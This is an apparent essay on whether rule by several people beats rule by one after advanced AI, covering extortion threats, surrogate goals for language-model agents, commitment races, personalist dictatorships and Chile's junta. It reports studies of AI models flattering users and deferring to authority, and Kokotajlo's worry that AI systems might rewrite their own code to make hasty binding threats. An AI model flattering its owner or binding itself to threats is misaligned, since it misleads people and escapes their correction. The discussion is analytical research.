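Threats do damage whether they succeed or fail. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. She demands $1,000. If Bob believes her, he saves $9,000 by paying. But Alice gains nothing by pressing the button after he refuses, so she has to commit in advance to make him believe her. She might do this by building an AI agent that will press the button if he refuses, even if she changes her mind. If Bob wrongly thinks she is bluffing, the agent presses the button and they lose $10,500 between them.

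Successful threats move resources to those willing to threaten others. Forethought points out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to do this, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. In the auction model, if a rival extorts half the budget of an equally rich bodhisattva before the bidding, the bodhisattva can buy only a quarter of the distant galaxies, and the future is worth 0.25 instead of 0.50.

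How bad executed threats are depends on how a moral view weighs bad things against good ones. Some views give suffering more weight than an equal amount of happiness, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than anything good enough to make up for them. The table shows whether Forethought thinks trade and compromise would lead to a future with most of the achievable value if a small but meaningful share of resources went to executed threats.

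| Moral view | Most of the achievable value? |
|---|---|
| Upper limit on value, applied after subtracting bad from good; bad things don't weigh heavily | Likely |
| The same, but bad things weigh heavily | Unlikely |
| Separate limits for good and bad, with the limit for bad at least as large | Unlikely; worth zero at most |
| An upper limit for good, but no limit or a much larger one for bad | Unlikely; probably worse than nothing |
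| No upper limit; bad things don't weigh heavily | Uncertain; unlikely unless the correct view is resource-compatible with the others |
| No upper limit; bad things weigh heavily | Unlikely |

On views that set separate limits on total good and total bad, one solar system full of suffering might be enough to get halfway to the limit on bad. If threats were carried out using a millionth of the reachable galaxies, 20,000 galaxies would be filled with suffering, which would almost reach that limit. Forethought thinks that if rulers could prevent such threats, compromise would fall short only on linear views.

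Suppose instead that value is linear and bad things count ten times as much as good ones. Executed threats use 5 per cent of all resources, and the other 95 per cent does as much good as possible. The future is then worth

0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.45

so a twentieth of the resources has destroyed more than half of the value. If threats used about 9 per cent, the future would be no better than an empty universe. If good and bad counted equally, threats that used 5 per cent would reduce the value only to 0.90.

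On a view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying a limit, the future in this example could still be close to ideal, because the surplus of good over bad is worth billions of galaxies. Bad things would have to count more than 19 times as much as good ones to outweigh them. Forethought's pessimism about the second row of the table therefore seems right only if bad things count for far more than good ones or threats use a larger share of resources.

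Executed threats could also cancel the advantage of having more rulers. When a quarter of potential rulers are bodhisattvas and a quarter are rivals, the auction model gives a value of 0.48 with five rulers and 0.25 with one. If bad things count ten times as much as good ones, executed threats cancel that advantage once they use just over 2 per cent of resources. If good and bad count equally, they cancel it at about 16 per cent. Both figures assume that carrying out the threat is bad by the correct moral standard, which it may not be. For example, smashing the target's statues of himself might upset nobody else. But most people hate to see others suffer, so an extorter has a good reason to threaten to cause suffering.

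Nobody has a good estimate of how much value would be lost to executed threats. Forethought says it hasn't looked into the problem closely, and that there is very little public writing about threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them. Still, in his online summary of the essay, Will MacAskill lists threats as one of three big challenges for compromise, and says they could easily destroy much of the future's value or make the future worse than nothing.

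### Refusing to pay and banning threats

If Alice knows that Bob will never pay, she has no reason to threaten him. But Bob has to convince her before she commits herself, and if another ruler also cares about animals, she can threaten to harm animals anyway and hope that the other ruler pays. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann warns that a policy of never paying makes threateners worse off, so they may punish whoever adopts it to discourage others from doing the same. The punishment would fall on whatever the ruler most wanted to protect. Baumann thinks that refusing might still be valuable despite this risk.

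The rulers could instead ban threats, but a ruler who expects to gain from extortion has little reason to agree, and Forethought doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be both acceptable to everybody and stable. It might be easier to ban the means of carrying out threats. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study "disarmament", in which players promise not to take certain actions and the others can detect a breach by watching what happens. For example, rulers might promise never to build computers designed to run suffering minds. Detecting a breach afterwards would deter a ruler who feared the consequences, but it would not protect the victims of the first breach.

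### Making threats harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a ruler gives their AI so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the ruler really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the term.

Baumann gives the example of someone who decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extorter who would have threatened to kill this person can now threaten to make the sphere. Ideally, the target responds as they would have to the death threat, so they may still give in. But if they refuse, the extorter makes the sphere instead of killing them.

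A surrogate goal therefore doesn't stop extorters from gaining resources. It also fails if the extorter doubts that the goal is real, or finds the old threat more effective. If platinum became scarce, the extorter might go back to death threats, and if it became cheap, they might make more threats than before. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides often won't know exactly how attractive one threat is compared with the other.

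Surrogate goals are harder to use when there are several rulers. Suppose four of five rulers care about the same population and each chooses a different surrogate goal. The fifth can put pressure on all four at once by threatening the population, but a threat against one ruler's surrogate goal affects only that ruler, so the fifth may prefer to threaten the population. The four could agree on a single surrogate goal, but each might then be tempted to switch to a less common one that attracted fewer threats. Baumann says that threats among many parties are poorly understood.

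In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give surrogate goals to AI agents built on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens to do harm, such as spending $100 on hostile advertising, and paired each threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Instructing a model to treat the two alike was much less reliable than training it on examples. A three-step procedure worked about as well as training and had the fewest side effects. The model decided whether somebody was threatening the surrogate goal, translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and then responded to the translation in a fresh context, where it couldn't see that the original threat was harmless. The tests covered only the target's response, so they don't show whether a rival ruler would trust the arrangement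 enough to burn money instead of buying the advertisements.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves everybody at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each lets a commission decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both send armies, they fight a war that costs each country 3 units. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

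The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only an unarmed leader, but to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice with the same apparent payoffs, so they should make the same decisions. But if both claim the desert, each country actually gets 1 unit instead of losing 3. If each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, as in one equilibrium of the game, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, because otherwise its unarmed leader could face an army.

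The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, suggests that AI systems could agree to simulate a war and honour the result. It also warns that parties who expect a harmless conflict may make larger demands. If the others foresee this, they may refuse to take part.

Rulers may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, which brings back the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) identifies conditions under which each party would choose to take part and would do at least as well as if it had conceded everything. But the result depends on assumptions about what each party expects from those who refuse to join, and the Center on Long-Term Risk is still studying how far those assumptions hold.

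Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 50,000 random two-player games of each of seven sizes. Letting the players pay one another made safe Pareto improvements more common and more valuable, but also tended to make agreeing on one harder. Another of their methods works in almost any game, but requires the players to sell a financial contract to an outsider. If a few rulers own nearly everything, there may be no outsider rich enough to pay much for it.

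### Races to commit

The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that surrogate goals may work only if the parties adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo explains why they might make other commitments first. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out their steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

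Two AI systems could each make the mistake of binding a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before learning that the other had done so. With five rulers, even modest demands can conflict, since if each insists on a quarter, the total is 125 per cent. Each ruler could promise to back down if demands conflicted, but a rival who knew about the promise would have a reason to demand more.

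Resolving to resist bullies can cause the same disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies severely, but one judges demands by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier contest between ecologists and welfarists, with odds of 80 to 20, those rules gave the welfarists about 33 and 34 units, so the two sides could end up fighting over a single unit.

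Kokotajlo argues that AI systems could bind themselves far more firmly than people can, by altering their own code, and that the pressure to commit first could make them do it before they had thought carefully. He sees this as a reason for concern even though brutal threats are fairly rare today and one might expect a very intelligent AI to see the danger, but he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* observes that the ability to inspect one another's code might make aggressive commitments more believable, and so more tempting, but would also let the parties verify promises to cooperate.

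A handful of rulers could agree early on that no commitment takes effect until after a waiting period, so that everyone has time to notice conflicting commitments and withdraw them. The agreement would fail if even one ruler had already made a binding commitment in secret.

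## Whether rivals make rulers wiser or worse

Other rulers can change what a ruler believes and wants, as well as what that ruler can get by bargaining. Some people expect independent equals to improve a ruler's judgement, because equals can argue back when everybody else is afraid to. Others expect rivals to frighten one another into cruelty, and think a ruler with nobody to fear would slowly become a better person. Both effects could happen at once, and whether rivals are good for a ruler would then depend on which effect is larger.

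### Equals who can argue back

Somebody who seizes a country alone will probably be surrounded by people who depend on them for everything and won't press unwelcome arguments very hard. Forethought expects much the same of a small group with a uniform ideology, such as the officials of one presidential administration. Rulers who disagree and don't depend on one another could challenge each other's views. Forethought guesses that going from one ruler to between 10 and 100, or from one uniform group to several, brings most of this benefit. A joint coup by an AI laboratory and a head of state might therefore leave wiser rulers than a coup by either alone.

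For rival rulers to make one another wiser, they also have to spend time together. If each sees only friends and flattering AI systems, five rulers are no wiser than one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each ruler has a 20 per cent chance of starting out with a crucial moral insight, and that a ruler who lacks it has a 50 per cent chance of accepting it if at least one colleague has it. Each ruler's chance of ending up with the insight is then 20 per cent when ruling alone, 28 per cent with two rulers, 44 per cent with five and 59 per cent with twenty, and it never exceeds 60 per cent. But if there is an 80 per cent chance that all five rulers think alike, the figure for five drops to 25 per cent.

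The example assumes that only true insights spread. If mistaken rulers were as persuasive as correct ones, discussion would change opinions without making the average ruler more likely to be right. Advanced AI could make this worse, because each ruler might own a system that was better at winning arguments than at finding out who was right.

A ruler with rare values could also use AI labour to develop the strongest version of those values and then try to convince the other rulers. In Forethought's example, most value systems might be mainly about consciousness and leave out some entirely different kind of good. People without power could make the same case, but they might lack the AI to develop it or be afraid to argue for it, and the rulers might not take them seriously.

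A ruler wouldn't need other people to champion different values if they ordered their AI to make the best case for every known human value system and to invent millions more. Forethought calls such people superreflectors and guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 rulers would be one. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, the chance of having at least one is 1.4 per cent with a single ruler, 6.6 per cent with five and 19 per cent with twenty. A few rulers are therefore much more likely than one to include a superreflector, but most small groups still wouldn't have one.

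### Fear as a cause of cruelty

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), Seth Herd argues that secure power would improve most people. He assumes that nearly everybody has more empathy than sadism, and that circumstances largely determine how people behave and, over time, what they are like. Past rulers lived in terrible circumstances. Many risked torture and death for themselves and their families if they lost power, and all of them needed other people's labour.

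Herd thinks most suffering under dictators came from incompetence, ignorance and greed. Russian nobles exploited their serfs because freeing them would have ruined the nobles, and some of the worst abuses seem to have happened when a noble was already close to ruin. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would need nobody's labour, could make every subject richer than a king at almost no cost, and would have an adviser able to tell the truth. Herd expects that over decades or centuries, this ruler would hear criticism, ask the AI whether the critics had a point, and gradually change.

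On this basis he gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance that one person with secure control of superintelligence would produce a good or very good future, meaning one that its inhabitants and thoughtful people today would approve of. The remainder matches his 1 to 10 per cent risk of a truly terrible ruler, so the estimate assigns no probability to other dangers he lists, such as a decent ruler who never accepts that AI systems can suffer. If 5 per cent of rulers were terrible and 10 per cent of the rest made a permanent mistake that serious, the chance of a good future would be about 86 per cent. A future that people approve of may also fall short of the best achievable one, and on a linear view a popular utopia in one galaxy is worth almost nothing by comparison.

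He worries more about several rulers with separate AI systems than about a single ruler, because he thinks they would feel pressure to act drastically and would come to believe whatever justified it. But he thinks a small, cooperative group sharing one system would probably be safer than a single ruler. He repeatedly says he is very unsure of all this and has found almost no other close analysis of what people would do with unlimited power.

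One of his examples also supports the case for equals. A Soviet regional party chief assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production in Ryazan, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. The party chief was a subordinate who had strong reasons to please Khrushchev. An independent equal might have questioned the false promise, and an honest AI with access to the farm records could have too.

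### Would a secure ruler want to improve?

Herd's essay grew out of a debate with a writer who posts as cousin_it and argues that abuse grows with the difference in power. Leopold was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. That comparison can't settle whether the difference in power caused the abuse, because the Congolese were both less able to resist and more profitable to exploit. cousin_it's stronger point is that a ruler who needs nobody has no particular reason to keep existing people around and could replace them with new creatures.

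The two disagree less about rivals. cousin_it also expects competition to favour rulers who care least about ordinary people, because helping people uses resources that could go towards winning, and argues that competition can consume any amount of resources. Herd replies that intense competition would probably be brief, and that even 1 per cent of a rapidly growing economy would make everybody better off than ever before. But they mainly disagreed about whether a few people or very many should have powerful AI, so their debate bears only indirectly on the choice between one ruler and five.

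Critics of the idea that security improves people also say that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something has gone wrong in their lives, and superintelligence could supply endless distractions. One critic imagines giving absolute power to a three-year-old whose every wish is granted and who faces no difficulty without asking for it. There is little reason to expect that child to grow into a wise adult, and an adult ruler with the same power might not grow wiser either.

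Even centuries of reflection may not make a ruler wiser. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a ruler sincerely asks for help in becoming wiser. Over 300 years, the chance that they ask at least once is 95 per cent. But if there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that they alter their own mind in a way that removes any wish to improve, the chance that they ask before doing so is only one in three, however long they rule. Among five independent rulers with the same odds, the chance that at least one asks in time is 87 per cent, though that ruler would still have to influence the others.

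Herd answers that the ruler doesn't need to change. Someone who even slightly prefers others to be happy rather than suffer can tell the AI to make people's lives better. This would be enough for a pleasant future, but it means giving up hope that time would correct the ruler's moral mistakes.

A ruler who is physically safe may still worry about what others think of them, as many people do, and might control culture to stay admired. Herd accepts this concern but considers it far milder than the fear of being tortured after a coup, and thinks the easiest way to be popular is to give people what they want. The ruler could also have the AI make everybody adore them.

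A commenter on *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* called the argument wishful thinking, because people who torture others for a small profit are cruel even if they have a motive. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter once a superintelligence could produce everything. That would remove one temptation, but someone willing to badly hurt others for a little money might also do it for a little amusement.

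### Experiments on power

Psychologists can test how briefly feeling powerful affects people, but they can't test the effects of absolute power. *Out of Control!?*, a 2015 paper on self-control and helping, describes earlier experiments in which people made to feel powerful tended to put their own desires first, empathised less and took less notice of others. It also describes newer work suggesting that power amplifies the tendencies people already have. In one such study, people who felt powerful behaved more antisocially when thinking about their personal selves than when thinking about their social selves. If power mostly amplifies existing tendencies, a ruler's character at the start matters more than Herd's argument suggests.

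Power doesn't always have this corrupting effect. *When those who know do share*, a set of experiments from 2019, found little sign that power made people withhold useful information from their group. But it cites earlier findings that powerful people tend to distrust advice. If rulers do the same, an honest AI would help less than Herd hopes, and so would an outspoken equal.

Being watched may also matter. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022) showed 140 people either a film meant to arouse a desire for power or a nature documentary, then let them divide money between themselves and a stranger in need. The power film's effect on giving depended on whether the experimenter could see the donation. A ruler might likewise want to impress equals who are watching, although subjects could be an audience too.

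The result most favourable to Herd comes from *The benefits of prosocial power motivation in leadership* (Friederichs, Waldenmeier and Baumann, 2023). Among 383 leaders, those who were better at regulating their emotions were more inclined to use power to help and guide others. That fits the idea that calm people use power kindly. But the study measured a personal trait, and a ruler who panics easily might still panic when completely safe.

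The participants in these studies still had to obey the law and live among people who could refuse them. The studies are therefore some evidence about how power affects behaviour in ordinary life, but almost none about whether centuries of safety would improve someone's character.

### AI advisers that flatter

The evidence about AI advisers, at least current ones, is more direct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice. These requests included 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases. Forum votes are an imperfect moral standard and reflect mostly American norms, but the gap between the models' judgements and the votes is large.

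In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or one designed not to flatter. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering AI mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the reason. The version of the study published in *Science* in 2026 reported three experiments with 2,405 people and found that even a single conversation could have such effects.

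These results support both sides. Developers can evidently build an AI that doesn't flatter, so an honest adviser is possible. But people like the flattering kind, and a ruler could choose either. Herd expects a superintelligence to flatter only if the ruler asks it to, and says that the ruler would remember having asked. Today's models flatter without being asked. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, described the same situations to models in different words and found that emotional pressure or a plea for validation often increased flattery, while instructions against flattery tended to reduce it. Herd agrees that current AI is highly sycophantic but thinks that a system capable of superhuman strategy would have to know when it was distorting the truth. He also concedes that rulers tend to surround themselves with flatterers and might tell their AI to flatter them too.

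*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) points out that a human sycophant wants some advantage, whereas a language model has no interests to advance. A ruler therefore can't make a flattering AI more honest by promising not to punish it, as they might with a nervous minister. They could retrain it, though, which would be harder to do with a rival of equal power.

It is unclear whether AI models would flatter rulers more than ordinary users, and the two studies cited here did not include users who owned the model. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' mistaken opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed, and did so more when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the belief to others. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that skill labels alone are too weak a test, and that models defer more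 to people of higher socially recognised rank, such as a qualified physician rather than a medical student.

Elon Musk owns a chatbot, Grok, whose answers about him have varied. In January 2025, *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reported that Grok said he was not. Later that year, Grok ranked him as the world's top human, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history's greatest human*. An owner's AI can evidently criticize him at one time and flatter him at another, though neither answer shows whether anyone instructed Grok to give it.

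### How large the effects would have to be

In the auction model, when a quarter of potential rulers are bodhisattvas and a quarter are rivals, the future is worth 0.25 with one ruler and 0.48 with five. Security would have to raise a lone ruler's chance of being a bodhisattva from 25 to 48 per cent for one ruler to do as well as five. Alternatively, competition could cancel the five rulers' advantage by turning about half of the would-be bodhisattvas into rivals. If both happened, smaller changes would be enough, such as a rise to 35 per cent for the lone ruler and a fall to 18 per cent for each of the five. No experiment comes close to measuring changes like these.

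A group sharing one AI could benefit from argument with less fear of one another, provided its members trust each other and still disagree. Those conditions are hard to combine, because people often trust those who think as they do. Like-minded rulers might also get less honest advice from their AI than a single ruler would. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that all five models it tested deferred to a wrong claim markedly more often when several authorities backed it than when only one did.

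## How members of a ruling group restrain one another

Even a ruler who never grows wiser or kinder may show restraint if a colleague can block them. Past dictatorships give the best evidence of how well this works, because one man dominated some and a junta or party leadership ran others. But all of them needed soldiers and officials, so some of the lessons may not apply to rulers with obedient AI.

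### Dictatorships with one dominant leader

Political scientists call a dictatorship personalist when one leader, rather than a party or junta, controls appointments, policy and the security forces. Joseph Wright's index, set out in the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, combines eight signs of personalism, including whether the dictator personally controls the security apparatus, fills high offices himself, promotes officers purely for loyalty, purges the military and creates a paramilitary group.

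Personalist leaders seem more likely to start wars. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of dictatorship started military conflicts. Civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Weeks argues that these insiders are sceptical of force and can hold a leader to account for using it badly. Officers in a junta can also hold their leader to account, but they are less sceptical of force. A personalist leader has no insiders who can do this, and the men who reach that position tend to have traits that make them more willing to fight.

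Colleagues who can remove a leader therefore prevent a war only if they oppose it. A council of laboratory executives might behave like the civilian insiders Weeks studied, and a council of generals might behave like the juntas she studied. But either council could become more warlike once machines did the fighting, because its members would lose fewer soldiers and less public support in a war.

In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues concluded that repression increases as power becomes more personal. They measured degrees of personalism instead of sorting regimes into two categories. Part of this link may come from how researchers measure personalism. A dictator who takes over the secret police and founds his own militia scores higher on Wright's index, and both steps also give him tools of repression. Five rulers with an obedient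 AI police force would have such tools too.

The evidence on economic growth is weaker. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared growth in democracies, personalist autocracies and autocracies with stronger institutions from 1960 to 2010. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries, shocks that hit every country in a given year, and each country's recent income. They repeated the comparison with eight sets of GDP figures, eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of personalism. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, whether economies grow more slowly under personalist regimes depends on the measure of personalism. When slower growth does appear, it is typically in personalist dictatorships and not in autocracies in general.

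The definition of personalist rule matters more than the statistics when choosing between one ruler and five. Blattman and colleagues call rule personalist if power is concentrated in an individual or a small elite. A country run by five cronies can therefore fall into the same category as a country run by one man, and any penalty for personalist rule may apply to both.

*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) examined the spread of economic outcomes as well as the average, using data on more than 180 states going back as far as 1789. Growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies, both between countries and within them. This fits the idea that concentrated power produces more extreme outcomes, good and bad. But democracy gives a say to millions of people, so the lower variation might come from their influence and not from having a few rulers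 instead of one.

Knutsen also found that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies. This may not be evidence in favour of rule by a small group, because a ruling party contains far more people than its top committee. The Soviet Politburo usually had fewer than twenty full members, but the Communist Party had nearly 20 million in the late 1980s. Those members staffed the ministries, ran the factories and passed information upwards. If a party's advantage comes from its millions of members rather than its top committee, a committee that replaced the members with AI would lose that advantage.

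Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, in an article excerpted in Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, observe that when personalist regimes collapse, they tend to give way to new dictatorships, as in the Democratic Republic of Congo after Mobutu, or to failed states, as in Somalia after Siad Barre. A lone ruler of the world would probably also leave no independent body able to choose a successor. If one of five rulers died, four would remain, although they might fight over the dead ruler's share.

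### Cause or symptom

Personalist rule may partly result from the same dangers that lead to repression and war. *The Rush to Personalize* examines how leaders gather power after failed coups. A leader who has survived a plot has reasons to purge the army, put relatives in charge of the police and arrest opponents at the same time. If fear causes both the personalisation and the arrests, making the leader share power with a few colleagues would not necessarily reduce the arrests, and might increase them if the leader suspected any of those colleagues of plotting.

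A second complication is that personalist leaders may differ from other leaders to begin with. If Weeks is right that they tend to be people who use force, some of their wars would have happened even with a committee around them. Blattman and colleagues compare each country with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences such as geography but not for a change of leader.

The total effect could therefore be much smaller than the raw comparison suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that personalist regimes are twice as repressive as collective ones, and that half of the excess would exist anyway because of threats or the leader's character. Adding real colleagues would then cut repression by a quarter, rather than the half that the raw comparison implies. Frantz et al. interpret their result as causal, and it would be surprising if removing every check on a leader had no effect.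 But the historical studies are not randomized experiments, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

### Who gets paid

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, explains why a larger ruling group might treat outsiders better without being any kinder. The selectorate is everybody with some potential say in who leads, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and monopolies, or with public goods that everybody enjoys, such as clean water and safe streets. Private goods are the cheaper way to please ten generals, but split among ten million voters they leave each with almost nothing, so a leader who needs that many supporters has more reason to provide public goods, which also benefit people outside the coalition.

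Suppose a leader has 100 units to spend and chooses whatever mix the supporters like best. Each supporter values private pay at the square root of the amount they receive, and public goods at a tenth of the square root of total public spending. With *W* supporters, the fraction of the budget that goes on public goods is

*W* / (*W* + 100)

The table treats a lone ruler as a coalition of one. The last column compares how much an outsider, who gets no private pay, benefits from public goods with how much they would benefit if the entire budget were spent on public goods.

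| People in the coalition | Units spent on public goods | Private pay for each member | Outsider's benefit, as % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 22 |
| 20 | 17 | 4 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.009 | 95 |
| 1 million | 99.99 | almost 0 | almost 100 |

Five rulers still keep 95 of the 100 units for themselves. Outsiders get about twice as much benefit as under one ruler, because in this example the first few units of public spending do the most good, as vaccines or a sewer system might. If the value of each kind of spending instead grew in proportion to the amount spent, the five would spend nothing on public goods unless each valued a unit of public spending at least a fifth as much as a unit of private pay, the same condition that applied to shared moral goods. Below that threshold, moving from one ruler to five makes four more people immensely rich but doesn't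 benefit anyone else.

The theory also predicts how well a leader must treat the coalition. A supporter who backs a challenger risks being left out of the challenger's new coalition. If the challenger needs 1,000 people from a selectorate of a million, each defector has about a one in 1,000 chance of a place, so the incumbent can keep supporters loyal with small rewards. If the challenger needs three members of a five-person junta, the chance is three in five, and the leader has to offer much more. Members of a small, closed group therefore have strong bargaining power with their chairman, but this does little for people outside the group.

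Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, point out that selectorate theory takes institutions as given and models how people behave under them. It doesn't explain why a leader who needs five supporters this year will still need them next year. Obedient AI makes that gap serious, because a lone ruler with an AI army has no coalition, and each of five rulers might look for a way to rule without the other four.

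*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes what could happen to people outside the ruling group once AI and robots had ended elites' need for workers. Elites would gain from undoing reforms such as public education and would have no incentive to support a universal basic income. They might retreat into isolated palaces and eventually see no reason for the masses to exist. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, and it depends on elites who act only on incentives and don't care even slightly about other people. But under selectorate theory, outsiders can rely only on rulers' incentives to treat them well, and those are nearly as weak with five rulers as with one.

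### Chile's junta and the rule of unanimity

On 11 September 1973, the commanders of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police overthrew President Salvador Allende and formed a junta of four. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros disputes the usual view that the next sixteen and a half years were the personal dictatorship of the army commander, General Augusto Pinochet. His main evidence is verbatim transcripts of the junta's secret meetings, which a retired officer lent him on condition of anonymity.

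The commanders had first talked of taking turns as president. Pinochet put an end to that in 1974 and took the presidency himself, but in return the others got rules that limited his power. Decree-Law 527 and later measures partly separated the power to govern from the power to legislate. Pinochet ran the government, but the junta could pass laws only by unanimous agreement, so the head of the navy could veto his laws.

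Pinochet later tried to take over the legislative power too. According to Barros, the navy and air force commanders defended the junta against him, and the constitution of 1980 was the compromise that ended the dispute. In 1978 Pinochet and the other two commanders expelled the air force's Gustavo Leigh, his most outspoken opponent in the junta, and most of the air force's generals left with him. But Leigh's successor, Fernando Matthei, inherited his seat and his veto.

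Chile's 1980 constitution restrained the junta, even though it looked like a device for keeping Pinochet in power. It stopped the junta from changing the constitution on its own authority and set up a constitutional court that could rule against the government. Voters approved it in a plebiscite on 11 September 1980, under a dictatorship that allowed little opposition, and Barros records that it took effect six months later. When the junta's candidate for the next presidential term was put to a plebiscite, the junta could not simply decide the result. Voters rejected the candidate, Pinochet, on 5 October 1988. Matthei, a member of the junta, admitted the defeat to reporters that night, before the government did, and a civilian president took office in March 1990.

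The unanimity rule did not protect the regime's victims in the meantime. Agents of the state killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people and tortured tens of thousands. The Supreme Court still sat, and lawyers could still file the Chilean equivalent of habeas corpus, but the courts failed to protect people from the repression that followed the coup. Barros finds that in those years no institution could constrain the junta when its members agreed. Vetoes within a ruling group therefore protect outsiders only if a member is willing to use one for them.

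Chile's commanders could restrain one another because each had his own base of power. The three armed services had been separate organisations long before the coup, and Barros thinks this is why the junta's rules, including its unanimity rule, lasted. He concludes that pluralism within the ruling group is the basic condition for institutions to limit a dictatorship. If Pinochet had ruled with officials who all owed him their jobs, he could have ignored the same unanimity rule.

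The case also shows that outsiders can gain from rules that weren't meant for them. The commanders wanted rules to protect themselves from Pinochet, and fifteen years later some of those rules helped voters remove him. If one person had ruled from the start, those rules might not have existed. Chile is only one country, so it can't show how often this happens. The case also calls for caution about the statistics, because researchers who treated Chile as a standard example of one-man rule may have counted a collective regime as a personalist one. *Personalization and Institutional Constraints* (2001) argues from the same records that Pinochet never achieved the supremacy those researchers attributed to him.

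### Which restraints survive obedient AI

Resignation was a weak restraint even in Chile, where losing most of the air force's generals didn't bring Leigh back. It works when the person who leaves is hard to replace or when the departure alarms others who matter. Obedient AI makes officials easy to replace. When one of the rulers resigns, it may even help the others, because a member who leaves a five-person council gives up a veto and makes it easier for the other four to agree. Threatening to resign would restrain them only if the shared AI system stopped working, or could do much less, whenever a seat was empty.

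Subordinates mostly lose the power to refuse orders once AI does their work. How much of that power the rulers keep depends on how they share control of the AI. If one system needs approval from several rulers, each can still refuse, and that refusal is more reliable than a Chilean commander's was, provided nobody can trick or bypass the system. If each ruler has a separate system, a ruler can decline to take part in another's project but can't stop the other from doing it alone.

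A leak can restrain a ruler only if someone is willing to leak and the audience has some power to respond. An obedient AI system won't call a journalist, and a public that can't strike, vote or riot effectively may be unable to act on the news anyway. Leaks between rulers could still be very important. If one of five rulers is building a secret weapon and a second finds out, telling the other three may be enough to stop it. Under a lone ruler, nobody threatened by such a secret would have the power to respond. This check is weaker if one ruler controls the others' AI advisers, because that ruler can then control what the others find out.

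Barons and parliaments used to restrain rulers by withholding troops or money, and this kind of restraint survives best where members of a ruling group keep separate assets. Gehlbach and colleagues describe models in which a dictator who relies on the army for repression gives it the power to demand concessions or overthrow him. A robot army would not make such demands, but whoever supplies its chips, electricity or software might. Carvalho imagines AI companies cutting off a whole country from critical systems, which he compares to a national strike. A ruler who owned the data centres could similarly cut off a colleague who owned the drones. This leverage lasts until the colleague builds his own data centres, and it does not help people who own neither data centres nor drones.

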